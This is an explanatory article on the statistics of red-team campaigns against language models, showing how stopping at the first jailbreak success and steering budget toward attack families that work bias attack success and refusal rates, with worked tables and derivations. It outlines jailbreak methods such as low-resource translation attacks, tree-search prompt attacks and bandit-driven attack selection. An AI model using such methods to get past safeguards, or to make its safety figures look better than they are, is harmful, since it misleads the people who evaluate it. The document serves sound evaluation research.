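# How adaptive stopping and attack allocation distort refusal-rate statistics in red-team campaigns

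## What a red-team campaign counts

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. AI developers and outside testers use it on the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with a crime or giving dangerous instructions. They write inputs that might get past those safeguards, or generate them with software, and record what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A red team can adapt its tests to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every model.

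Testers often summarize a campaign with one figure, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of attacks that worked, or the resistance rate, which is one minus the ASR and is often called the refusal rate. The figure depends not only on the model but also on when the testers stopped, how they divided their budget among attacks, and whether they kept attacking a weakness after first exploiting it. Different choices can therefore produce different figures for the same model, yet readers compare these figures across models and take the model with the lower ASR to be safer.

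### The table behind the figure

A campaign is all the attempts that testers make against one model under one plan and budget. In a table of its records, each row is an objective, which is one harmful outcome the testers try to obtain, such as an answer to a forbidden request. Each cell is an attempt, which consists of one adversarial input for that objective and the model's response. A judge, which may be a person, a text-matching program or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes the response and the original harmful request and returns 1 or 0.

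In the invented results below, five objectives receive six attempts each. Attempts 1 to 3 belong to one attack family (a group of attempts that share a general method), and attempts 4 to 6 belong to another.

| Objective | 1 (family P) | 2 (P) | 3 (P) | 4 (family Q) | 5 (Q) | 6 (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| B | refusal | **success** | refusal | **success** | **success** | harmless answer |
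| C | harmless answer | refusal | refusal | refusal | **success** | refusal |
| D | **success** | **success** | refusal | **success** | **success** | **success** |
| E | refusal | empty reply | empty reply | refusal | harmless answer | refusal |

Nine of the thirty attempts succeeded, so the per-attempt rate, successful attempts divided by all attempts, is 30%. The per-objective rate is the share of objectives with at least one success. B, C and D each had at least one, so it is 60%. ASR@k is the share of objectives with a success in the first k attempts. It is 20% at k = 1, where only D had succeeded, 40% at k = 2, and 60% from k = 5 onward. The per-objective rate equals ASR@6 here because every row has six attempts. In a campaign with rows of unequal length, it would not correspond to ASR@k for a single k.

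All of these figures circulate under the name "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues complain that the name suggests a share of attacks when the published number usually reflects a share of goals. Usage is not uniform, though. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of three Anthropic models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, divides confirmed successes by attempts and warns that a request attacked in several disguises enters the denominator several times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count by objective:

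$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t\le K_i \text{ on objective } i \text{ succeeds}\right]$$

Here n is the number of objectives, K is the maximum number of attempts the plan allows on each, and K_i is the number the testers made on objective i. The bracket is 1 if the judge recorded any success in the row and 0 otherwise. K_i may be smaller than K, so the testers can abandon a row after its first success. Doing so does not change this statistic as long as the judge was right about that success, because a row with one success counts the same as a row with five.

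Counting by attempt and counting by objective can disagree about which of two systems is safer. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, both bare and inside software that turns the model into a scientific agent. With one model and one style of rewording, the bare model gave harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts and an agent named STELLA in 22.7%. But at least one of the three attempts succeeded for 36% of requests to the bare model and 40% of requests to STELLA. Converted back to counts, the bare model gave 40 harmful answers across 18 requests, and STELLA gave 34 across 20. A gap of two requests could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence about STELLA. But the two measures can disagree in a sample of any size, even without luck.

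### Resistance is wider than refusal

Twenty-one of the thirty attempts in the table failed, which gives a per-attempt resistance rate of 70%. But the model refused only sixteen times, or in 53% of attempts. The other five failures were three harmless answers and two empty replies.

Harmless answers can be very common. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data and then translates the response back. When they read the 50 final responses from one target, the open model Vicuna, 31 turned out to be the request itself in English again; the model had apparently taken translation to be the task. A program that searches for phrases of refusal finds none in such a reply and scores it as a success, though the attacker has gained nothing. In the chemistry experiments of Lee and colleagues, the bare GPT-6-Luna model gave harmful answers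 to 2.7% of direct requests and explicit refusals to 46.0%, so about half of its responses, at the least, were neither. Inside an agent named DrugAgent the refusals dropped to 8.7%, and the harmful answers dropped too, to 1.3%. Someone who followed only the refusal rate would have reported a collapse in safety. (A keyword search counted the refusals and a panel of model judges the harmful answers, so the two figures do not divide up the responses exactly.)

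Sometimes a separate filter intercepts a request, and the model never answers it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, recorded compliance in 21% of cases, a non-compliant message in 77%, and a safety filter error in 2%. The study excluded the errors from its analysis because there was no model response to classify. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, separates three outcomes: a block by the system, a refusal by the model, and safe output without a refusal. On that benchmark, GPT-5 had a higher share of non-harmful outcomes than Gemini-2.5, and most of GPT-5's were refusals.

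*SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, classifies empty replies as "unclear", neither refusal nor compliance. In Franco's campaign they count as resistance, because a judge can never find harm in an empty reply. This has a large effect, since in the matched comparison Opus 4.8 returned some text to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Whether empty replies should count as resistance depends on the reader's concern. A would-be criminal gets nothing from them, but a developer who wants to know how the model behaves when it does engage has to exclude them. "Resistance rate" is the accurate name for one minus the ASR, and "refusal rate" fits only where someone has counted refusals.

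### Three questions about one table

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, which is the exact quantity an evaluator wants to know, from the estimator, which is the rule that turns records into a number, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adopts this framework from international guidelines for clinical trials and requires an estimand to specify four things: a measurement, a population, a procedure for collecting data and handling gaps in them, and a way of aggregating the results. In a red-team campaign, the judge's criterion supplies the measurement, and the objectives and attacks of interest make up the population. Aggregation is the choice between counting attempts and counting objectives. Rules about when to stop and what to try next are part of the data collection procedure,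 which evaluators can easily leave unstated when they publish ASRs.

Leaving the estimand unstated causes problems even when there is no attacker. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, notes that evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without saying whether it describes performance on a benchmark's fixed items or on the wider universe of similar items. Likewise, the 60% in the invented table is exact for objectives A to E but a very rough guess for the thousands of forbidden requests that resemble them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further and argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and the sampling plan, so changing any of the last four changes the rate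 even if the model stays the same.

A reader of a red-team result may want to estimate the probability that a single attempt, drawn from a stated mix of objectives and attack families, succeeds. A company that expects many casual attempts needs it to predict how many will succeed. The per-attempt rate estimates this probability well if the testers fixed the number of attempts of each kind in advance.

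Someone worried about a determined attacker will care more about how many objectives can be achieved within k tries, which is what ASR@k estimates. The figure needs to come with the value of k, because it rises with more tries even if the attack does not improve. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works one time in a hundred, independently on each try, has a 1% chance of at least one success after one attempt and about a 60% chance after ninety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of rate for an automated attack tool named Shade. It explains that the tool deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so the per-attempt rate shows how often an attack succeeds, not whether the model can be broken at all. In several domains, including cyber and influence operations, attempts on the Beam model rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find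 a working attack in most scenarios. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the per-attempt rate would greatly underestimate what a patient attacker can do.

The remaining question is how much effort a break takes. In the table, D broke on the first attempt, B on the second and C on the fifth. A and E had not broken when the testers stopped, so their breaking points, if they exist, are somewhere beyond six attempts. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ended before the event occurred. The average over the three broken objectives, 2.7 attempts, understates the effort because it leaves out the two that were hardest to break. A similar caution applies to Franco's finding that successes come early. In a tree-search attack on Fable 5, where an attacking model grows and prunes a set of candidate prompts, 247 of 477 successes came at the first of three steps.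 But the attack failed on most objectives, and the count doesn't show how much effort breaking those would take.

### Searching and measuring

Much red teaming is not meant to estimate any of these quantities. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of practice at Microsoft, describes red teaming as going beyond safety benchmarks by emulating real attacks on complete systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns against treating it as a contest to capture as many "gotcha" flags as possible, and says its value lies in awareness of how a product might fail. On this view a campaign is a search for failures, and one good example is a result, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". A reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but as Kaur notes, even many failed attempts at a rare output do little to show that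 it cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, and that the number of attack rounds can significantly influence what a team finds.

Testers make a search efficient in three ways. The simplest is first-success stopping, which ends work on an objective as soon as one attempt succeeds and so shortens some rows of the table. After attempt 2 on objective B, the developers have an example to study and repair, and four more attempts would cost money and teach them little. Testers also use adaptive allocation, choosing the next attack or objective based on earlier results. *AdversaBench* (2026), an automated red-teaming tool, favours the types of attack that have earned the best results so far while still occasionally trying others. A real attacker would probably do much the same. Finally, testers drop broken objectives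 and spend the freed attempts on the unbroken ones, where the undiscovered failures are, which lengthens the rows for those objectives.

None of this does any harm until someone ranks models by the search records. Suppose the testers had stopped each row of the invented table at its first success. They would have made 20 attempts instead of 30 and recorded 3 successes instead of 9. The per-attempt success rate would have fallen from 30% to 15%, and the resistance rate would have risen from 70% to 85%. If they had then spent the ten spare attempts on A and E without success, the success rate would have fallen to 10%. Steering can also raise the rate. Family Q succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts and family P in 3 of 15, so testers who noticed the difference early and moved the whole budget to Q might report a success rate near 40% for the same model.

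Suppose a second model faces all thirty attempts and yields to six, a per-attempt rate of 20%. It is more resistant than the first model, which yields to 30% on the same grid. But if the first model is tested with first-success stopping, its rate is 15%, and the second model looks weaker. Binette and Reiter call this a rank reversal, an evaluation that puts two models in the opposite order to their true performance. Such reversals are why Chouldechova and colleagues insist on comparable estimands before comparing ASRs.

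Counting by objective removes only part of the problem. First-success stopping doesn't change ASR@k, but the order of the attacks does. If family Q had gone first, ASR@1 in the table would be 40% instead of 20%. No single k describes the campaign once the testers have dropped the broken objectives and given A and E eleven attempts each but D only one.

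## Mathematical results on stopping at the first success

First-success stopping halved the per-attempt success rate in the invented table, from 30% to 15%, without any change in the model's responses. Real campaigns also use this rule. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, one iterative attack stopped once an automatic scorer recorded a success. Some algebra shows how large the effect can be, and that the rule raises the success rate within a single row of the table while lowering it over the whole campaign. Testers who average the rows' rates therefore err in the opposite direction from testers who add the rows up.

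The derivations assume that every attempt on an objective has the same chance p of success, independent of earlier attempts, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Under these assumptions, any distortion must come from the stopping rule. Real campaigns don't quite meet these assumptions, for example because an attacker who learns from refusals may raise p over successive attempts.

### One objective, attacked until it breaks

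Let N be the number of the attempt that breaks the objective. For N to equal n, the first n − 1 attempts must fail and the next must succeed, which has probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. Statisticians call this the geometric distribution. Its average is 1/p, so an objective with p = 5% takes 20 attempts on average. The finished row holds one success in N attempts, a success rate of 1/N, and the average of that rate over many such rows is

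$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}=\frac{p\,\log(1/p)}{1-p}$$

The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = −log(1 − x), with x = 1 − p and natural logarithms. At p = 5% the result is 15.8%, which is 3.2 times the true chance. The relative error grows as the objective gets harder. The average row overstates p by a factor of 1.4 at p = 50% and 4.7 at p = 1%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) derives the same formula for a procedure that samples from two sources in turn and stops at the first success from one of them.

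The sum exceeds p because its first term is already p. A break on the first attempt happens with probability p and gives the row a rate of 100%. At p = 5%, these rows alone contribute the full 5 percentage points, and every later break adds more. Other rows can't offset this, because a rate can't go below zero.

Real testers eventually stop even if they haven't succeeded. Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, remarks that almost every practitioner sets a maximum sample size because resources are limited, but that theorists had paid little attention to the capped version. With a cap of K attempts, a row that never breaks has a rate of zero, and the sum above ends at n = K. The first term is p and the rest are positive, so the average still exceeds p for any cap above one. At p = 5% and K = 10, the average is 13.1%.

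Other stopping rules also produce this upward bias. Shin and colleagues call a stopping rule "optimistic" if a better result on any attempt can make sampling end sooner but never later. They prove that under such a rule, when nothing else about the sampling depends on the results, the expected value of the final sample average is at least as high as the true average. First-success stopping is optimistic with or without a cap. Bruss and Paindaveine (2025) study another optimistic rule in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, in which a player stops once wins exceed losses by a set number and reports the win rate. If a player tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, the reported proportion of heads will average π/4, or about 79%.

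### Adding the rows up instead of averaging them

If every objective has the same p, testers can nearly eliminate the bias by dividing total successes by total attempts. This works because, by Wald's identity, the expected number of successes equals p times the expected number of attempts whenever the stopping rule uses only past results and the expected number of attempts is finite.

To prove it, let X_n be 1 if attempt n would succeed and 0 otherwise, and let N now be the number of attempts the testers make, whether or not the objective breaks. The number of successes in the row is the sum of X_n over the attempts made. Whether the testers make attempt n depends only on attempts 1 to n − 1, so it is independent of X_n. Therefore

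$$E[\text{successes}]=\sum_{n\ge 1}P(N\ge n)\,E[X_n]=p\sum_{n\ge 1}P(N\ge n)=p\,E[N]$$

Without a cap, first-success stopping yields exactly one success in an average of 1/p attempts, and the ratio is p. With a cap of K, the expected number of successes is the chance of a break within K attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$. The expected number of attempts is

$$E[N]=\sum_{n=0}^{K-1}(1-p)^n=\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

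and the ratio is again p. So for the objective with p = 5%, the same uncapped rule gives 15.8% as an average of ratios and 5% as a ratio of averages.

The distinction has a long history in puzzles about families that keep having children until they get a child of a particular sex. Steven Landsburg's *A Big Answer* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, illustrates it with a block where three families have four girls each and a fourth has twelve boys. Half the children are girls, but the average family is 75% girls. *Mathematics of Family Planning in Talmud* (2024) gives the counterpart of Wald's identity, which is that under every rule of the form "continue until there are at least n boys and k girls", the average number of boys divided by the average number of girls equals the odds of a boy at each birth. These rules include those of two rabbinic schools, one requiring a boy and a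 girl and the other two boys.

A campaign has a finite number of rows, however, so its pooled rate is still biased because the denominator is random. If every couple stops at its first son, the expected share of girls in a country with one family is 1 − log 2, or 30.7%. With k families it is roughly 1/2 − 1/(4k). *A Common Structure Behind Birth Stopping Rules* (Viana, 2026) gives an exact series for any number of families, but it requires the event that ends a row to have a probability of at least one half, and few harmful requests succeed that often. When the success probability p is smaller, a standard approximation is that the pooled success rate exceeds p by an average of p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of objectives. With 50 objectives and p = 5%, the pooled rate would average about 5.1%.

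One of Landsburg's readers objected that if the number of children is fixed, the expected share of girls is exactly one half. That is correct, because the denominator then doesn't depend on the results. Landsburg answered that fixing the number went against the spirit of the problem. A red team can fix its number of attempts by moving to a fresh objective after each success and stopping at a preset total. If all the objectives have the same p, its pooled rate is unbiased.

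Statisticians have also used such stopping rules on purpose. Haldane pointed out in a letter to *Nature*, *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), that counting a fixed 1,000 blood corpuscles might give a frequency of 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, needlessly precise for many purposes, or 1% with an error of 0.31 points, too rough to tell from 2%. A standard error of a tenth of the true frequency p requires about 100(1 − p) successes, so it makes sense to count until enough successes have occurred. Haldane proved in a companion article, *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate when sampling stops at the m-th success in n trials. The plain ratio m/n is therefore too high on average. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that this bias may be considerable when m is small.

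First-success stopping sets m to 1, the smallest possible value. This makes Haldane's formula unusable, because it gives zero for every row that took more than one attempt and 0/0 for a row that took exactly one. Only one unbiased estimate of p exists for a single uncapped row. An estimate g(N) is unbiased only if $\sum g(n)(1-p)^{n-1}=1$ for every p, which requires g(1) = 1 and g(n) = 0 for all other n. The estimate is therefore 1 if the first attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not, regardless of what the testers did afterwards.

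### Objectives that differ

Pooling works so well above because all the rows estimate the same p. Harmful requests are not equally hard to obtain, so now give objective i its own chance p_i. Wald's identity holds row by row, and with many objectives the pooled per-attempt rate approaches

$$R=\frac{\sum_i p_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1-(1-p_i)^K}{p_i}$$

This is an average of the p_i, weighted by each objective's expected number of attempts. With a cap of 100, an objective at 50% gets 2 attempts, one at 5% gets about 20, one at 1% gets about 63, and one at 0% gets all 100. The easiest objectives, which are the model's worst weaknesses, therefore get very little weight. Without a cap, the weights are 1/p_i and R is the harmonic mean of the p_i, which depends mostly on the smallest of them.

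The error always has the same sign. Writing $\bar p$ and $\bar w$ for the plain averages over objectives,

$$R-\bar p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,w_i)}{\bar w}$$

where the covariance is negative if high values of p go with low values of w. They do, since an objective that breaks more easily receives fewer attempts. The pooled rate therefore falls below the mean single-attempt rate, and the resistance rate comes out too high, whenever the cap exceeds one and the objectives differ.

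Shin and colleagues give a formula of nearly the same form for a single source of data. The bias of its observed average is minus the covariance between that average and the number of observations, divided by the expected number of observations. For one objective, a high observed rate goes with a short row, so the covariance is negative and the bias is upward. Short rows therefore contribute to both errors, because an average over rows gives a lucky short row as much weight as a long one, while pooling gives too little weight to objectives with short rows.

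The pooled rate also equals ASR@K divided by the mean number of attempts per objective. Each objective adds at most one success to the numerator, however weak the model is on it, but a hard objective can add as many as K attempts to the denominator.

How much this matters depends on how widely the chances of success differ between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these chances can spread out with hardly any change in their mean. They put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The mean single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But as randomness increased, the chance of success fell for many prompts, while more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it, so the share of prompts with at least one success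 in 49 rose.

Two invented examples, both with a mean success probability of 20%, show how such differences can change the pooled rate when attempts stop at the first success. If every objective has p = 20%, the pooled rate is 20%. If one objective in five always breaks and the rest never do, then under a cap of 49 attempts per objective, the average objective takes 39.4 attempts and yields 0.2 successes, for a pooled rate of 0.5%. The reported resistance rate would be 80% in the first case and 99.5% in the second, though a single attempt on a random objective has a 20% chance of success in both.

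### Two models that swap places

Suppose model A has a sharp split in its defences. Half of its objectives break with chance 50% on each attempt and the other half with chance 1%. Model B is uniform, with every objective at 3%. Testers attack 100 objectives on each model, stop each one at its first success, and give up after K = 100 attempts. The expected counts are:

| | Objectives | Attempts per objective | Total attempts | Successes |
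|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, p = 50% | 50 | 2.0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Model A, p = 1% | 50 | 63.4 | 3,170 | 31.7 |
| Model A, all | 100 | 32.7 | 3,270 | 81.7 |
| Model B, p = 3% | 100 | 31.7 | 3,175 | 95.2 |

For the hard half of model A, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99^100 = 36.6%, so 63.4% of those objectives break, after an average of 0.634/0.01 = 63.4 attempts each. For model B the chance of survival is 0.97^100 = 4.8%. The weak half of model A supplies 50 of its 82 successes but only 100 of its 3,270 attempts, about 3%. These are the results by four different statistics:

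| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean single-attempt rate | 25.5% | 3.0% | B |
| Average of the rows' own success rates | 36.9% | 10.8% | B |
| Pooled per-attempt rate | 2.5% | 3.0% | A |
| ASR@100 | 81.7% | 95.2% | A |

The mean single-attempt rate and ASR@100 rank the two models differently because which model is safer depends on how many tries the attacker has. Someone who makes one attempt is more than eight times as likely to succeed against model A as against model B. An attacker with a hundred tries per objective will succeed on nearly every objective against model B, but will fail on more than a third of the hard half against model A. The two ASR@k curves cross at about k = 34.

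The pooled rate answers neither question. It is the chance that an attempt picked at random from the log succeeded, and the stopping rule decided which attempts are in the log. A reader who took it for the chance that a casual attempt succeeds would credit model A with 97.5% resistance when the correct figure is 74.5%. For model B the same statistic is accurate, which is what makes the comparison so misleading. Nor does the pooled rate alone give any warning, since a third model with every objective at 2.5% would have the same pooled rate as model A. (In one campaign of 100 objectives, chance would also matter: by a normal approximation, model B would have the lower pooled rate about one time in nine.)

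The pooled rate agrees with ASR@100 only by coincidence, as changing the cap shows, so this agreement does not make it a rough guide to persistent attacks.

| Cap K | Pooled rate, model A | Pooled rate, model B | ASR@K, model A | ASR@K, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.0% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 54.7% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 95.2% |
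| None | 2.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |

At a cap of 50, model A has the higher pooled rate but the lower ASR@50. The pooled order reverses at a cap of 64, so a laboratory using a cap of 50 and another using a cap of 100 could publish opposite rankings of the same two models. Model A's pooled rate also falls from 25.5% to 2.0% as testers become more persistent, even though persistence can only uncover more of its failures.

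The success rate falls because the mix of objectives still under attack changes, even though the chance of success on each objective stays the same. At the first attempt, the average chance on model A is 25.5%. Most of the easy objectives break almost at once, and the average chance among those that survive five attempts is 2.6%. After ten attempts it is 1.05%, barely above the average for the hard half. A plot of success rate against attempt number would slope steeply downward, which could be misread as the attacker running out of ideas or the model becoming more resistant.

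### Spending the saved attempts on the survivors

A plan with up to 100 attempts on each of 100 objectives allows 10,000 attempts in total. On model A, stopping at the first success leaves about 6,730 of them unused. Suppose the testers use these on the objectives where no attempt has succeeded yet. About 18 such objectives remain, practically all from the hard half.

Each of the 18 takes another 100 attempts on average, so the testers need about 1,830 more and will almost certainly break them all within the budget. They finish with 100 successes in about 5,100 attempts, and model A's pooled rate drops from 2.5% to 2.0%. On model B they need only about 160 more attempts, and the rate stays at 3.0%. The gap in model A's favour doubles from half a percentage point to one, even though the testers have now broken every objective on both models.

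The general argument needs no particular rule for moving the budget. Shin and colleagues extend Wald's identity to several sources of data sampled in an order that depends on earlier results, and it holds for each source separately. The pooled rate is therefore always an average of the p_i weighted by expected attempts, however the testers divide their effort. Moving attempts to the survivors increases the weights of the objectives with the lowest p_i, so it pulls the average further down. (Choosing among attacks by their results introduces a separate bias.)

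Objectives that never break make the effect worse. Suppose the hard half of model A had p = 0 instead of 1%. Under the cap of 100, the testers would record 50 successes in 5,100 attempts, a pooled rate of about 1%. If they used the rest of the 10,000 attempts on the unbreakable half, the rate would be 0.5%, and with a budget of 20,000 it would be 0.25%. The reported resistance would then mostly reflect the size of the budget, rising from 99% to 99.75% even though half the objectives still broke on every second attempt on average.

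### When the distortion disappears

If every objective has the same p, as in Model B, the weights don't matter, and the pooled rate estimates p under any cap, apart from the small excess of about p(1 − p)/m. But testers can't assume that p is the same for every objective, and they can't check this from totals alone. Chouldechova and colleagues note that problems of this kind are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs.

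The other remedy is to make the same number of attempts on every objective, regardless of the results. All the weights are then equal, and the pooled rate is an unbiased estimate of the mean single-attempt rate. Ten attempts on each of model A's 100 objectives would total 1,000, less than a third of the number the stopped campaign made, and would estimate the mean rate of 25.5% with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for those objectives. They would give much less information about the hard half than the stopped campaign did, because it made most of its attempts there.

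The distortion is also slight when K times p is small for every objective, because few rows then end early. With a cap of 10 and a success chance of at most 1% per attempt, the expected number of attempts per objective is between 9.6 and 10, so the weights are almost equal. An objective with a 50% chance in the same campaign would average about two attempts and get about a fifth of the weight of the others.

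## Mathematical results on choosing attacks as results come in

Stopping at the first success shifts a campaign's attempts towards the objectives that are hardest to break. But when testers choose among kinds of attack, they usually shift attempts towards whatever has been working, which raises the pooled success rate. Less obviously, this also distorts the success rate recorded for each kind of attack, often downward.

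### Attack families as slot machines

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, called arms, that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull gives information about only one machine, so the gambler must divide the pulls between finding the best machine and profiting from it. In a red-team campaign, each attack family is an arm, each attempt is a pull and each success is a payout.

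*RedTWIZ* (2025), an automated red-teaming system, treats its attacks this way and compares four rules for choosing the next one. Round-robin uses the attacks in turn. Epsilon-greedy picks an attack at random 30% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest success rate so far. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus to each attack's success rate, which is larger for attacks with fewer attempts, and picks the attack with the highest total. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each attack's true success rate, draws a value from each distribution, and picks the attack with the highest draw.

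Of the four rules, only round-robin ignores the results. To describe how the others respond to them, Shin and colleagues imagine that each arm has a list of outcomes fixed in advance, and that each pull reveals the next one. A sampling rule is "optimistic" if changing a failure to a success on an arm's list can increase, but never decrease, the number of pulls that arm gets by a given time. Epsilon-greedy, UCB and the common forms of Thompson sampling are all optimistic.

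### Why a family's recorded rate comes out too low

Suppose testers try an attack family ten times, abandon it if every attempt fails, and otherwise continue to 100 attempts. If the family's true success rate is 20%, they continue in 89% of campaigns, and the recorded rate averages 18.1% across all campaigns. If the true rate is 2%, they continue in only 18% of campaigns, and the recorded rate averages 0.53%, about a quarter of the true rate.

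The error arises because the testers make 90 more attempts after a lucky start, which pull the recorded rate back towards the truth, but none after an unlucky start, so the recorded rate stays at zero. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that under a broad class of rules, every arm's average falls below its true mean in expectation, unless the number of times the arm is pulled doesn't depend on its results. These rules favour an arm more when its average is higher, other things being equal, and when they pass over an arm, its results don't affect the choice among the others.

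The covariance formula that gave an upward bias for rows stopped at their first success also gives the size of this error. Let p_a be the true success rate of family a, N_a the number of attempts with it, and $\hat p_a$ its recorded rate. By Wald's identity, the expected number of successes, $E[\hat p_a N_a]$, is $p_a E[N_a]$. Subtracting $E[\hat p_a]E[N_a]$ from both gives $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_a,N_a)=(p_a-E[\hat p_a])\,E[N_a]$, or

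$$E[\hat p_a]-p_a=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_a,N_a)}{E[N_a]}$$

Under an optimistic sampling rule, high recorded rates go with many attempts, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

Nie and colleagues work out the smallest possible case exactly. Testers try two families once each and give a third attempt to the one that did better, or to family 1 if they tie. The biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2\quad\text{and}\quad-\tfrac12\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1)$$

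for families 1 and 2. If family 1 succeeds 20% of the time and family 2 succeeds 2% of the time, the recorded rates average 19.8% and 1.2%. In larger simulations with five arms, Nie and colleagues found at least three of the five averages below their true values in about two thirds of runs under a purely greedy rule and about three quarters under a version of UCB. With a fixed schedule, the share would be one half.

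More data corrects an early error in an attack family's measured refusal rate only if testers keep using that family. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, prove that the average for an arm (here, an attack family) converges to its true mean if the number of pulls of that arm grows without limit. Growth in the expected number of pulls isn't enough, because a rule might stop selecting the arm permanently in some fraction of campaigns, and the early error would remain in those campaigns.

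The *RedTWIZ* results include a possible example. One attack succeeded in 24 of 29 attempts under round-robin, 30 of 36 under UCB and 22 of 27 under Thompson sampling, or 81% to 83%. Epsilon-greedy used it only 7 times, with 4 successes (57%). The lowest rate came from the rule that used the attack least, as the theory would predict. But an attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed four or fewer times in seven attempts about one time in nine, so the low rate may be due to chance.

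Some adaptive rules instead bias an attack's recorded success rate upward. The bandit in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) chooses among more than 8 trillion combinations of instructions and bars each exact combination once it has succeeded, so it searches for related combinations instead of repeating a known success. For any single combination, this rule amounts to stopping at the first success, which causes the upward bias.

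### Stopping and reporting push the other way

Nie and colleagues' theorem applies to an arm picked in advance and a campaign of fixed length. Shin and colleagues call its message misleading because practitioners might conclude that recorded rates are always conservative. In practice, testers often stop when the results look good and then report the attack family that did best.

Their own theorem covers sampling, stopping and choosing with a single quantity, which equals 1/N_a if the testers report family a and zero if they report another. On average, the reported rate is too high or correct if an extra success for the family can only raise this quantity, and too low or correct if an extra success can only lower it. Optimistic sampling lowers the quantity by increasing N_a. Optimistic stopping raises it by ending the campaign sooner, which reduces N_a, and optimistic choosing raises it by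 making the testers more likely to report the family.

| Testers' decision | Example in a red-team campaign | Bias if the other decisions ignore the results |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Giving more attempts to families that have succeeded | Downward |
| Stopping | Ending the campaign once a family's success rate is high enough | Upward |
| Choosing | Reporting the family with the highest success rate | Upward |

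When testers use results to decide which attacks to try, when to stop and which result to report, the net bias can have either sign. Shin and colleagues determined the sign for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm. It stops when one arm has had a set multiple of the pulls given to all the others combined, and it reports that arm. Good results for the leading arm mean fewer pulls for its rivals, so the leader reaches the required multiple with fewer pulls of its own. Its reported average is therefore always biased upward, even though the sampling rule favours arms that have done well.

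The theory also applies when the arms are two models instead of two families. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternates between two arms and stops early only if the first is clearly ahead. The first arm's average came out too high and the second's too low. Testers who alternate attacks between two models and stop once one looks clearly weaker would likewise exaggerate the gap between them.

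Searching past records for the most striking moment adds a further bias, which the paper on risk and consistency calls rewinding. An example is a developer publishing the success rate from the week when it peaked.

The direction of the bias can also depend on which results reach the reader. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) shows that an arm's average can be too low over all campaigns but too high over those that meet some condition. The ten-attempt trial above is an example. The 2% family's recorded rate averages 0.53% over all campaigns but 2.9% over those in which it survived the trial, so a report that omits abandoned families would overstate the rate.

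### The mix of attacks usually matters more

All these biases concern the rate for a single attack family. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of attacks, because it weights each family, like each objective, by its share of the attempts.

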